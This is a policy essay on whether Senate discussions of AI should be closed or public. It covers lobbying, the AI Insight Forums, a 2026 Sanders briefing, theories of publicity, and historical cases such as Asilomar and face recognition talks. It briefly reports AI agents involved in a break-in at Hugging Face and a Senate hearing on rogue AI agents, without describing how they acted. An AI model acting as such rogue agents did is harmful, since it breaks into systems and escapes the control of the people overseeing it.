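The donor began with a 50 percent estimate that the member had voted the donor's way and has learned almost nothing since, whereas a published roll call would have shown the vote. But secrecy protects powerful members less. If a committee chair alone decides what goes into a bill, the donor can see the chair's choices by reading it.

Donors can also use threats. The Astral Codex Ten essay cites Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who describes fossil-fuel companies threatening to fund attack advertisements and primary challengers. The political scientist Alberto Parmigiani argues that recorded donations are only a fraction of those that interest groups threaten to make. If so, even the best records of campaign money understate donors' influence, and a secret ballot would remove some of that influence by keeping donors from knowing which legislators to attack.

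Kogelmann's other argument concerns who follows what lawmakers do. Subsidies for corn might make each corn grower much richer while costing each taxpayer a dollar or two a year, so the growers organise and the taxpayers don't. Websites already list every vote, but most people ignore them. Since it is hard to make the public as well informed as the growers' association, Kogelmann would have the association know as little as the public does.

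### Does money follow what legislators do in public?

The evidence that donors buy legislative action is mixed. Kogelmann cites a review by Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues, which called the evidence that contributions substantially influence votes "rather thin", and one by Thomas Stratmann, which concluded that money does influence votes. Kogelmann resolves the disagreement by looking at earlier stages of lawmaking, when members decide which bills get attention and which amendments go in.

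In their 1990 study of dairy companies' political action committees, Richard Hall and Frank Wayman found that the more money a sympathetic member of Congress had received, the more time and effort that member was likely to spend on the industry's behalf. That work included speaking up for it, offering amendments and attending markups.

But Hall and Wayman also counted work "behind the scenes". If donations bought effort the public could not see, lobbyists either learned about it some other way or were willing to pay without checking. They talk to staff and other members, and they can read drafts. Closing a meeting may therefore keep more information from the public than from a well-connected lobbyist. This is the main weakness in Kogelmann's argument, and it is especially serious for a proposal to close meetings while leaving votes public.

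Secrecy would also make it harder for voters to check that a member had kept a campaign promise. Kogelmann accepts this drawback. He thinks voters can instead judge a member by whether their lives have improved, or elect someone whose background and beliefs they trust. He also worries that having to keep popular promises leads members to pander. Voters who care strongly about one issue, such as AI, may not be satisfied with either substitute.

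Kogelmann argues in *Open versus Closed Deliberation* (2021) that legislators should deliberate in private "only if it is structured properly". He would add ways for outsiders to hold the group accountable and a particular procedure for choosing its participants. The AI Insight Forums had no such procedure, since four senators picked the guests and nobody outside could challenge the list.

His argument about bargains also applies poorly to expert sessions, which have no votes or amendments to hide. If secrecy protects legislators by keeping interest groups uninformed, the forums undermined that protection by giving industry 43 percent of the places. Lobbyists could watch a discussion that was closed to the public, and could note which senators came and, at the later sessions, what they asked.

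### The growth of lobbying after the 1970s

The Congressional Research Institute's strongest-sounding evidence is that lobbying rose dramatically in the 1970s "by every metric", and lobbying did grow. The political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson report in *Winner-Take-All Politics* (2010) that 175 companies had registered lobbyists in Washington in 1971 and nearly 2,500 did in 1982. The number of corporate political action committees grew from fewer than 300 in 1976 to more than 1,200 by mid-1980.

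The dates fit the institute's account fairly well. The House began recording individual members' votes on amendments in the early 1970s, shortly before both chambers opened their markups. But much else changed in Washington at the same time:

- Between 1970 and 1972 the federal government created the Environmental Protection Agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Companies suddenly had many more rules to fight, and Hacker and Pierson see the growth in lobbying largely as business organising in response.
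- New campaign-finance laws, and a 1975 ruling on how to apply them, cleared the way for corporate political action committees.
- The House moved power from committee chairs to subcommittees, which gave lobbyists more people to persuade.

Any of these could have increased lobbying even if every markup had stayed closed. Later growth also suggests that openness was not the only cause. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles lobbying disclosures, puts federal lobbying spending at about $1.45 billion in 1998 and $3.5 billion in 2010, an increase of roughly four-fifths after inflation. Congress barely changed its rules on open meetings during that time. A defender of the institute could reply that the internet made the same open records much easier to monitor, which is possible but hard to test.

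The timing of the federal reforms is consistent with the institute's theory, but also with several others. The American states would provide a better test because they opened their legislatures at different times. Researchers could check whether the number of lobbyists rose soon after each change, and whether it rose less in states that had not yet opened. Jeffrey Harden and Justin Kirkland made comparisons of this kind, but they studied how legislatures performed, not how many lobbyists there were.

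### What AI companies spend

Lobbying on AI grew quickly in the years around the forums. OpenSecrets counted 458 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2023 and 648 in 2024. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025, according to its disclosures. Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000 and then to about $3 million over the same years. These sums are still small for companies of their size. Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying on all subjects in 2025.

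The figures leave out much of the access that critics worry about. Companies must report how much they spend, which issues they raise and which chamber or agency they contact, but not which senators they met or what they said. The law also generally does not treat employees as lobbyists if they spend less than a fifth of their working time for the company on lobbying. A chief executive who visits a few senators will probably never appear in the register.

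Election spending is much larger. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped to fund Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulating AI. The industry is therefore funding opposing sides.

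Leading the Future also shows how interest groups can use a public record. In November 2025 it named as its first target Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill on the safety of advanced AI. This is the sort of punishment that Kogelmann and the Congressional Research Institute describe. But closing an expert session would not have protected Bores, because he had openly sponsored and campaigned for the bill. Legislators who want credit for a law cannot hide their support from its opponents.

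### A closed briefing without the companies

Closing the doors and choosing the guests are separate decisions, as a private briefing in 2026 shows. On 9 September, Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had invited his colleagues of both parties to hear about the "extraordinary dangers" of AI, after the break-in at Hugging Face. He planned an hour on Capitol Hill on the afternoon of 16 September with three speakers:

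- Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and former Google researcher who did much of the early work behind modern AI;
- Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI;
- Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the break-in.

*Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak at the briefing.

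The briefing did take place. Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Artificial Intelligence"), for the Greek edition of HuffPost, reported that Hinton attended the closed meeting at the Capitol on 16 September and warned on leaving that Congress had perhaps a year to set limits. Three days later, Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, quoted Tegmark as saying that concern was breaking through in Washington after the briefing. This suggests, but does not prove, that Tegmark attended. It is unclear whether Cotra attended or how many senators did.

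Tegmark's appearances are useful to compare because he has spoken in both closed and public sessions. He was a guest at the second AI Insight Forum, which was closed but included companies, and the Future of Life Institute published his *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), with five policy recommendations. In April 2026 he joined a panel that Sanders livestreamed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. All four panelists agreed that Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity was not overstated, and Tegmark put the chance higher.

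| Event | Open to the public? | Speakers | Industry's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second AI Insight Forum, October 2023 | No | 21 guests, including Tegmark | 8 of 21 |
| Judiciary subcommittee's AI hearings, 2023–24 | Yes | 21 witnesses | 13 of 21 |
| Sanders's panel, April 2026 | Yes | Four researchers, including Tegmark | None reported |
| Sanders's briefing, September 2026 | No | Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra planned | No AI company scheduled |

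Guests at the closed forum disagreed more than those on the livestreamed panel, none of whom thought the danger exaggerated. Industry held most of the seats at the public Judiciary hearings. Whether companies dominate what senators hear depends more on who is invited than on whether the session is open. Openness matters more for letting outsiders notice an unbalanced guest list and answer the guests' claims.

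Sanders's briefing left out the companies, but it still was not neutral. He had already proposed a pause in AI development, and a week after the briefing he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Tegmark wanted an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves medicines. Campaigners have less money at stake than companies, but they also want particular laws, and nobody from the industry could challenge their forecasts at a private briefing. Cotra's planned contribution differed because she could describe what the agents had done, and other investigators could check her account.

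Excluding the industry also gives opponents an easy objection. On the evening of the briefing, Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill by fellow Republican John Kennedy that would have required AI companies to build in a kill switch. Paul argued the next day that regulating something so widespread would require hearing from people in the industry, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). He was objecting to a sudden Senate floor vote, not to Sanders's guest list, but a senator could raise the same objection to any law that grew out of a briefing without the industry.

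Sanders could reply that senators heard plenty from the industry, given OpenAI's dozens of meetings, so an hour with the industry's critics may have made the private advice they received more balanced overall.

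## What is lost when there is no public record?

A closed-door expert session prevents outsiders from finding out what anyone said, even when companies and their critics both attend. Publishing a transcript later can fix this. The Federal Reserve's rate-setters meet in private, but the Fed publishes the transcripts five years later. The hosts of the AI Insight Forums also shut out the public, but they have never published a transcript.

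### The case for publicity

In *On Publicity*, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham made the classic case for legislatures to work in the open. "Secrecy is an instrument of conspiracy," he wrote, and so a regular government should not make a system of it. He thought legislators would do their duty more reliably if the public watched them, and that the public would more readily accept laws it had seen them make.

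Bentham also expected legislators to learn from people who read their debates, since someone outside the chamber often knows a fact that nobody inside does. He therefore wanted shorthand writers to take down the speeches and, when an assembly examined witnesses, the questions and answers. This matters particularly for technology, where an engineer reading a transcript may spot an error that the senators missed.

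Jeremy Bentham, who argued that legislatures should work in public, allowed exceptions when publicity would help an enemy, needlessly hurt an innocent person or punish a guilty one too severely. The US Senate's grounds for closing a committee hearing cover much the same cases, and neither list includes putting speakers at ease.

A public record of what experts tell senators about AI could be useful even if few members of the public know enough to judge it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), John Stuart Mill thought that having to defend oneself to others is useful even when they are not especially wise, because it forces people to decide beforehand what they will say if called to account. He also thought that an honest minority could restrain a dishonest majority. On a technical subject, a few dozen specialists reading the record might be enough to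 have this effect.

Bentham did not expect public scrutiny to make people trust their government blindly. In *Vigilance and Confidence*, the political scientist Jonathan Bruno interprets Bentham as believing that trust and distrust go together.

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. This test can be applied without an actual audience. For example, a large state that plans to annex any small neighbour whose territory gets in its way cannot announce the plan, because the small states would unite against it. Kant took this need for secrecy as a sign of injustice.

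Whether a practice passes Kant's publicity test depends on how its principle is worded. A raid on a mafia is not unjust just because police cannot announce its date, and they can announce a general policy of surprise raids. The AI Insight Forums easily pass the test if their principle is worded generally, because the hosts said beforehand that senators would hear experts in private and the plan survived the announcement. A guest's conduct could still fail the test if, for example, a company endorsed regulation on television while privately asking senators to block every specific bill, because announcing that policy would defeat it.

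People who apply Kant's publicity test to themselves are judging their own conduct. The legal philosopher David Luban concluded that officials are most likely to choose policies that could withstand publicity if those policies are likely to face it.

In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson also argue that officials must actually give citizens reasons in public, not just imagine doing so, and may keep secrets only if citizens can debate the case for secrecy itself. A Senate committee does something like this when it votes on the record to close a hearing on one of the published grounds. The forums' hosts held no such vote.

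Jürgen Habermas considers publicity part of what makes a law legitimate. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he argues that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. Those people cannot all meet, so public debate has to bring their objections to the legislature, and they cannot object to an argument they have not heard. But Habermas had also warned in *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962) that public proceedings can turn into a show staged for the audience, which is close to Rounds's complaint about grandstanding.

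### What an audience does to an argument

The Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster explained how publicity might improve debate even among selfish people, an effect he calls "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". A speaker who wants a subsidy can hardly tell a public meeting that it would make them richer, so they offer a reason others might accept, such as jobs. They must then stick to that reason or look like an opportunist. They may even come to believe it, because people find it uncomfortable to say one thing and think another.

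Speakers are under pressure to be consistent only if people remember what they said. A company could tell a closed forum that it supported licensing, then tell a public hearing a year later that licensing would ruin start-ups, and only people who had attended both would notice.

James Madison saw the same pressure as a reason for secrecy. He thought that if delegates to the 1787 convention had stated their first positions in public, they would have felt obliged to defend them, whereas in private they could be persuaded by a better argument. Both men could be right, since an executive who changes position may well be evading something, while a senator hearing about AI audits for the first time ought to be free to change their mind.

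The evidence for the first part of Elster's argument is weak. Daniel Naurin found no such effect among business lobbyists. Nina Eliasoph found that activists talked about justice and the common good in private but made more self-interested arguments in front of an audience. Activists may think the public finds self-interest more believable than idealism.

The political theorist Simone Chambers explained in *Behind Closed Doors* (2004) why publicity sometimes improves the reasons speakers give and sometimes cheapens them. Because someone may question them, speakers can be pushed to give their best reasons and to choose ones that people with different interests could share. But publicity can also tempt them into what she calls plebiscitary reasons, which are shallow or manipulative appeals to what everyone already feels. Arguments made in closed sessions may therefore be narrower but more serious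 than those made in public, which may be public-spirited but empty.

At the Senate's September 2026 hearing on rogue AI agents, Ruben Gallego had a pointed exchange with Marius Hobbhahn, while Rick Scott spoke in slogans about the Chinese Communist Party. Both were on camera, so cameras alone cannot explain the difference. Whether anyone asks follow-up questions probably matters more.

### Publishing the reasons but not the discussion

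In *A "Selection Model" of Political Representation* (2009), the political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes transparency in process, where the public can see the discussion, from transparency in rationale, where the public sees the decision and the reasons for it. She thinks transparency in rationale is often enough. As a compromise, legislators could discuss half-formed ideas in private, then publish their conclusion with the facts and arguments behind it so that outsiders could test them.

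Researchers in Sweden have tested whether people will accept such an exchange. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin and colleagues gave participants short written scenarios about representatives making decisions in schools. They varied how much the scenarios revealed about the decision-making, then measured how far participants accepted the procedure. Openness could raise acceptance, but representatives who met behind closed doors could also win it by carefully justifying the decision afterwards.

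Openness can also backfire. De Fine Licht's *Do We Really Want to Know?* (2011) describes an experiment in which seeing more of how a health service sets its priorities could lower people's trust. In later work, de Fine Licht found that openness did less good when a decision weighed money against lives than when it concerned a less sensitive subject. Much of the debate about AI is similarly sensitive. A transcript of the eighth forum, with each guest's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, might well have alarmed more readers than it reassured.

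These participants were reacting to written scenarios, in a country where people trust public bodies more than Americans do, so the results may not carry over to Congress. The experiments also measured acceptance rather than the quality of decisions, and people may accept a bad decision because someone has explained it well.

Another weakness of explanations after the fact is that the people who were in the room write them. Pitseys, in *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, draws on experience as an adviser in the talks over Belgium's sixth state reform, which left the country without a federal government for more than 500 days in 2010 and 2011. Pitseys accepts that privacy helped the negotiators agree. They could try out borderline readings of the constitution because everyone understood that each proposal would be read and deleted.

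But the closed negotiations also kept ideas from being discussed. Four of the eight parties had supported electing some members of parliament from a single nationwide district, so that politicians would have to campaign in both language communities. Newspapers discussed the proposal at length, and the other four parties never explicitly rejected it. The most influential negotiators nevertheless kept it off the agenda. Saying "twenty-seven", the number of newly elected Flemish nationalists, was enough to end the matter. The public went on debating the proposal after the negotiators had dropped it.

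Leaks made things worse, as negotiators released partial or even false information to gain an advantage. Some of the documents they received contained small deliberate differences, such as spelling mistakes, to help trace whoever passed them to the press. According to Pitseys, relations between the negotiators were at their best when the media called them terrible.

Pitseys argues that citizens cannot tell whether privacy improved the discussion, because only the people who chose privacy know. Pitseys does not conclude that public talks would have been better reasoned. The argument rests on one adviser's account of a constitutional bargain, and an expert session involves less bargaining. But citizens have the same difficulty judging the AI Insight Forums, because the evidence that senators behaved better without cameras comes from people who were in the room.

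Transparency in rationale could partly answer Pitseys if the published reasons included the arguments that lost. The hosts of the forums left all dissent out of their summary of the ninth forum. They could have included the objections without making speakers less candid by leaving out their names.

### The letter of 2023 and the article of 2026

Two advocacy groups objected to closed meetings on AI before Schumer announced the forums. In a letter of 6 June 2023, Schumer (2023) told colleagues about three briefings for senators only, on the state of AI, how the United States could keep its lead, and what the Defense Department and intelligence agencies were doing with the technology. Antonio Torralba, head of AI teaching and research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was to speak at the first on 13 June, according to the Congressional Record (2023).

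Two days after that briefing, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the youth group Encode Justice wrote to Schumer. They supported bipartisan legislation on AI but objected to off-the-record meetings. "The work of the Congress should be conducted in the open," they wrote, in a passage quoted by Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, both of the Center, had helped to write the letter. It had three requests:

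- that Schumer make the materials from the briefings available;
- that future meetings be open to the public;
- that he consider people whom AI policy discussions often leave out, particularly those whom badly designed systems affect directly.

The case for a public record was strongest for Torralba's briefing. A professor's introduction to what AI can and cannot do contains no obvious secrets, and the Senate could have posted a recording the same day. The case was weakest for the briefing on defence and intelligence, since spy agencies can say little about their methods in public. The hosts could have treated these two briefings differently, but they closed all three briefings and then all nine forums.

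The hosts partly met the first request by posting guests' written statements from the second forum onwards. In his statement to the sixth forum, Chris Lewis, president of Public Knowledge, which campaigns for free expression and an open internet, asked for a comprehensive federal privacy law. The hosts also published their plan for that session, which set aside the first hour for privacy and the second for liability (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*). But there is no public record of whether a company objected or a senator asked Lewis how such a law would work.

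Some guests or their employers gave their own accounts. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, reported that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan urged senators on 1 November to give the public a right to know which of developers' claims about AI are proven and which are false. Such accounts are useful, but a speaker's employer has little reason to include the rebuttals.

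Hickok and Rotenberg returned to the subject on 30 November 2026, when the Democrats had just won back the Senate and were debating who should lead it. They call the closed forums a "consequential mistake" that, in their view, contributed to the failure of bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data. They argue that without public hearings, "neither the press nor the public had much understanding" of the proposals or of the need to act. Whether a bill passes depends on much besides publicity, though, and Schumer blames Senate Republicans for the failures.

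This is factually wrong, because committees held public hearings on AI in the same months. Richard Blumenthal chaired one the day before the first forum, and John Hickenlooper's subcommittee held another that week, titled "The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence" (Lazzaro, 2023, *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I*). The article's title also blurs the difference between a hearing and a forum, which matters because Senate rules would have made it harder for a committee to meet in private.

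A narrower version of their claim is more plausible. The first forum drew attention away from the hearings and towards a room closed to reporters. Had the same people met in front of cameras, more voters would probably have heard the arguments, though nobody has measured how much they would have learned. Some of the forums' own guests also criticized Schumer's closed-door approach when the Senate AI roadmap appeared in May 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*.

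Hickok and Rotenberg support their case with opinion polls. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026, according to the Pew Research Center. In NBC's exit poll at the 2026 midterm elections, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. These figures show that Congress answers to a worried public, but not whether the closed forums left people uninformed. Public worry grew even though the forums were closed, but a voter can fear AI without knowing what a particular bill would do.

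Critics of closed sessions make their best comparison with the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, where Rotenberg testified. It dealt with some of the most sensitive material in government and still held public hearings. It also interviewed more than a thousand people, mostly in private, so its example supports adding public sessions more than abolishing private ones.

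### Checking, answering and citing

Hickok and Rotenberg's article itself depends on a public record. It quotes Hickok's testimony to the House Oversight Committee in March 2023 that the country lacked the guardrails, laws, public education and government expertise to manage AI. Three years later, readers can look up the full statement and decide whether it was right, but they cannot do this for a forecast an executive made aloud at a forum. Even Miller's tracker, the closest thing to a record of the discussions, does not make clear which question the guests at the first forum were answering when they raised their hands.

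Groups outside the room could still write letters, but they had to guess what they were replying to. On 17 October 2023, Access Now joined more than 85 digital-rights groups in urging lawmakers to work closely with civil society. A week later, as the second forum began, 24 organisations asked Schumer to put workers at the centre of the debate, according to Turkopticon, which represents people who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, such as labelling data for AI.

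These groups could criticise the guest list because it was public. Access Now named only three civil-society organisations at the second forum. Turkopticon, relying on a report by Axios, counted 12 industry guests out of 21, though the affiliations printed in the Senate AI roadmap give a count of eight. Outsiders could use either count to argue about balance, but without a transcript they could not dispute anything the industry guests had said.

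A public hearing gives an absent group slightly more than a closed session does. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was not a witness at Hickenlooper's hearing, but the subcommittee printed his letter in the U.S. Senate's record of it, in the same volume as the witnesses' statements.

The New York State Senate (2026) went further with a hearing on 15 January 2026 about the risks of AI and a proposed state law, the New York AI Act. It posted a video of the whole hearing and all the written testimony, then published a report that summarises each of the six panels and gives every witness's comments. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who chaired the hearing, stressed a consensus, as Schumer had. She said all the witnesses agreed that AI can and should benefit society, and that this requires government and industry to put guardrails in place together. Readers can check her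 claim against the video.

Courts and agencies can consult the printed record of a public hearing. The lack of such a record for a closed session would affect them only if the session led to a law. For the forums, they would have only the guests' prepared statements and a summary without names.

A committee often makes up for part of the missing record by holding a hearing on the bill or writing a report on it before the full Senate votes. But a committee report explains the bill in its final form. If senators dropped a stricter version because a guest at the closed session had exaggerated its cost, an agency could read the whole report without learning that.

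## What happened when earlier technologies were discussed in private and in public?

American scientists, officials and legislators used private and public meetings to work out rules for new technologies long before the AI Insight Forums, and the results of most of those meetings are now known. The five cases here cover genetic engineering in the 1970s, digital copyright in the 1990s, and face recognition, medical innovation and cryptocurrency since 2014. The useful questions about each are who called the meeting, who came, what the public could see, what came out of it and who objected. Some are only loosely comparable to the forums, because scientists organised the genetic engineering conference and an executive agency ran the face recognition talks.

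### Recombinant DNA: from a conference vote to federal rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine bacterial genes with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The biologist Robert Pollack phoned him in 1971 to object that bacteria living in the human gut might end up carrying the virus's genes. In July 1974 a committee that Berg led for the National Academy of Sciences asked researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. It also called for an international meeting and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research.

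The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes it almost hour by hour, but Fredrickson was hardly a neutral historian, since he ran the NIH when it turned the meeting's conclusions into rules. Berg took suggestions for the guest list but made the final choice himself. About 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries came. Nearly all were molecular biologists, and a few were lawyers. Nobody attended on behalf of an organisation.

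Berg's committee also invited sixteen reporters, from publications including the *Washington Post* and *Rolling Stone*, on condition that they file nothing until the conference ended. The organisers taped the sessions for an archive and let any speaker ask them to stop the tape, but nobody did. The reporters' presence did not make the scientists noticeably polite. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, demanded a show of hands from one panel on how many of its members had handled germs that cause epidemics, and then criticised the grammar of its report. James Watson, who had helped to launch the pause on experiments, called for an end to it in front of everyone. The press condition probably helped the scientists speak openly, because their remarks could not alarm the public while the conference was still going on.

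The organising committee drafted a statement on the last night and presented it to the conference in the morning, with a decision due by lunch. Berg wanted an informal consensus, but the participants kept forcing votes. Stanley Cohen of Stanford protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. In the final show of hands, four or five of about 150 people voted against it, including the Nobel laureates Watson and Joshua Lederberg. The names and the rough count are known because reporters and participants wrote them down.

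The NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. In June 1976 the NIH replaced these rules with full guidelines, which matched the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. They called for sealed laboratories for the experiments judged most dangerous and for weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

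The main objection to the format came from Science for the People, a group of critical scientists. In an open letter to the conference, the group said that decisions "must not be made without public participation" and asked for the pause to continue until the public had a say. Participants passed the letter around but never formally discussed it. On the third evening, the lawyers similarly warned the scientists that government would insist on a role. According to Fredrickson, this warning made the scientists more determined to agree among themselves.

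Accounts of the press coverage after Asilomar differ. Fredrickson calls the attending reporters' stories generally laudatory, while Time's *Doomsday* describes newspapers full of scare headlines. Both could be right, because most newspapers had no reporter at the conference. Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings on the subject two months later. One critic compared the scientists to arsonists who had set up their own fire brigade.

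The NIH also held a public hearing on its draft guidelines. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Roy Curtiss, a prominent researcher in the field, was among those who raised the conflict of interest. He said the public might see scientists as having a stake in the rules for their own experiments, and asked the NIH to consult civic groups as well. Other critics pointed out that the rules would not bind privately funded research. The NIH nevertheless published the guidelines much as the experts had recommended.

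The most unusual public process took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council held a hearing on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines, about experiments at the local universities. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the debate, describes Mayor Alfred Vellucci putting provocative questions to biologists on both sides. After a second hearing, the council imposed a six-month moratorium and set up a review board of nine residents, who spent five months cross-examining experts for and against the experiments. In early 1977 the board recommended letting the work go ahead with slightly stricter precautions than the NIH's, and the council agreed. The board reached a workable answer in public, which is some evidence that laypeople can learn a technical subject in public when they have time to follow up their questions.

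Congress got less far. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1977), there was nearly a consensus that some federal law would come. The House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment (1977) heard testimony on three rival bills on 17 March, with Fredrickson as its first witness. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) lists 12 days of hearings between March and September. No bill became law, including a simplified version that Fredrickson personally endorsed in 1978.

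The bills might well have died even if Congress had discussed them in private, so their failure is weak evidence that the private meeting worked better than the public hearings. Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories* that by 1977 new findings had convinced several of the scientists who first raised the alarm that the research was safe, and that they were campaigning hard against the strictest parts of Kennedy's bill. They also feared that a federal law would leave states and cities free to add limits of their own. Because the bills failed, the guidelines still covered only federally funded work, a problem that critics at the NIH hearing had foreseen.

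### Digital copyright: the industries at the table

Asilomar's participants were writing rules for their own laboratories, but in American copyright law Congress has often asked the affected industries to write rules for everybody. The law professor Jessica Litman documents this practice in *Digital Copyright* (2001). It goes back to 1905, when the Librarian of Congress invited publishers, composers and other interested groups to conferences that shaped the Copyright Act of 1909. Film companies, then very new, took no part, and the Act did not mention films. In 1911 the Supreme Court held a film-maker liable for adapting the novel *Ben-Hur*, and Congress had to amend the law the next year.

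The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 came out of a similar process. In 1993 the Clinton administration asked a working group under Bruce Lehman, the head of the patent office and a former lobbyist for copyright owners, how copyright law should change for the internet. The group held public hearings, and its 1995 report recommended stronger rights for owners. The resulting bill stalled in 1996 because telephone companies, internet providers, libraries, universities and makers of electronic devices all opposed parts of it.

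Lehman had meanwhile taken his proposals to Geneva, where governments adopted two copyright treaties in December 1996. The administration could then ask Congress for a law to carry them out. Members told the opposing interests to negotiate, and in 1998 the entertainment companies and the internet providers reached a deal. Providers would not be liable for their customers' infringements if they removed material when a copyright owner complained. The resulting Act also made it illegal to break the digital locks on films, music and software, with a list of exceptions for particular groups.

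Committees held public hearings on the bill in 1997 and 1998, so anyone could read the parties' opening positions, but the bargaining took place in private. The outcome roughly fits David Stasavage's model of negotiation. The same companies that had deadlocked over the 1995 bill reached a compromise once they were talking privately while Congress waited for the result.

Litman objects that nobody in the talks represented ordinary people who read, listen and copy. Libraries and universities came closest, but they were mainly protecting their own institutions. Companies that did not exist yet could not be represented either. The exceptions therefore tended to be narrow and to suit whoever had asked for them, and she considers the result so complicated that even specialists have trouble with it.

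The Digital Millennium Copyright Act soon caused problems for computer security researchers. In April 2001 the recording industry warned Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, that he might face legal action under the Act if he presented a paper on weaknesses in a system for marking digital music. Felten withdrew the paper, sued, and presented it that August after the industry backed down. The Act had an exception for encryption research, but it was too narrow for researchers to rely on.

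However, groups absent from negotiations do not always lose. Video-sharing sites such as YouTube did not yet exist during the 1998 negotiations, but they later depended heavily on the protection that internet providers had won. They were lucky to need the same protection as telephone companies.

### Face recognition: open talks and a walkout

Open meetings are the obvious way to include people whom closed sessions leave out. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, took this approach to face recognition. It launched the project in December 2013 and held the first meeting in February 2014. Anyone could attend, and the agency webcast the sessions. The aim was a voluntary code of conduct that applied the privacy principles the Obama White House had published in 2012. Companies could choose whether to adopt the code, but regulators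 could hold those that did to its terms.

Participants met about a dozen times over 16 months, according to the law firm Mintz (2015). Technology companies and trade associations for retail and online commerce were on one side, and privacy and consumer groups were on the other. On 16 June 2015, all the privacy advocates who had taken part throughout announced that they were leaving, in a joint statement published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group (EFF, 2015). The law firm Hunton lists nine groups that left, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Consumer Federation of America.

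The talks broke down over whether people should be able to walk down a public street without firms they had never heard of identifying them by name. The advocates wanted the companies to accept this, but could not get agreement "even with that basic, specific premise", according to their statement, quoted in Common Dreams (2015). The trade association NetChoice said it hoped the groups would return, but that their absence "won't stop us from trying", according to AFP's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015). It thought agreement was possible on notice, data security and control over sharing data with outsiders.

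Alvaro Bedoya, who ran a privacy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* that most leading companies already turned face recognition on only if customers chose it, partly because of state laws. The associations representing them were defending a weaker standard than their members practised. A trade association has to avoid losing its most reluctant member, and Daniel Naurin's research suggests it has more reason to look tough when its members can watch. The open format may therefore have made the industry side less willing to compromise.

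The bigger obstacle was that the companies lost nothing by refusing. Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America wrote in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* (2015) that there was "no incentive for companies to agree to anything" that might restrict their business, now or later. The scientists at Asilomar expected the government to act if they did not, and the copyright industries knew that Congress could write the terms itself. The companies in the face recognition talks faced no comparable threat, and holding the talks in private would not have created one.

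The NTIA had opened its meetings to everyone, but one side wrote the resulting "best practices", which the remaining participants finished in June 2016. Bedoya and seven groups responded that the document did not deserve that name and that it confirmed the decision to leave (U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016)).

Because the process was open, outsiders could find out exactly which principle the industry would not accept, and they could judge the final document knowing who had walked out. In a closed process, both facts would have been harder to discover, and a convener could more easily have presented the result as a consensus.

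### Medical innovation: a listening tour with hearings attached

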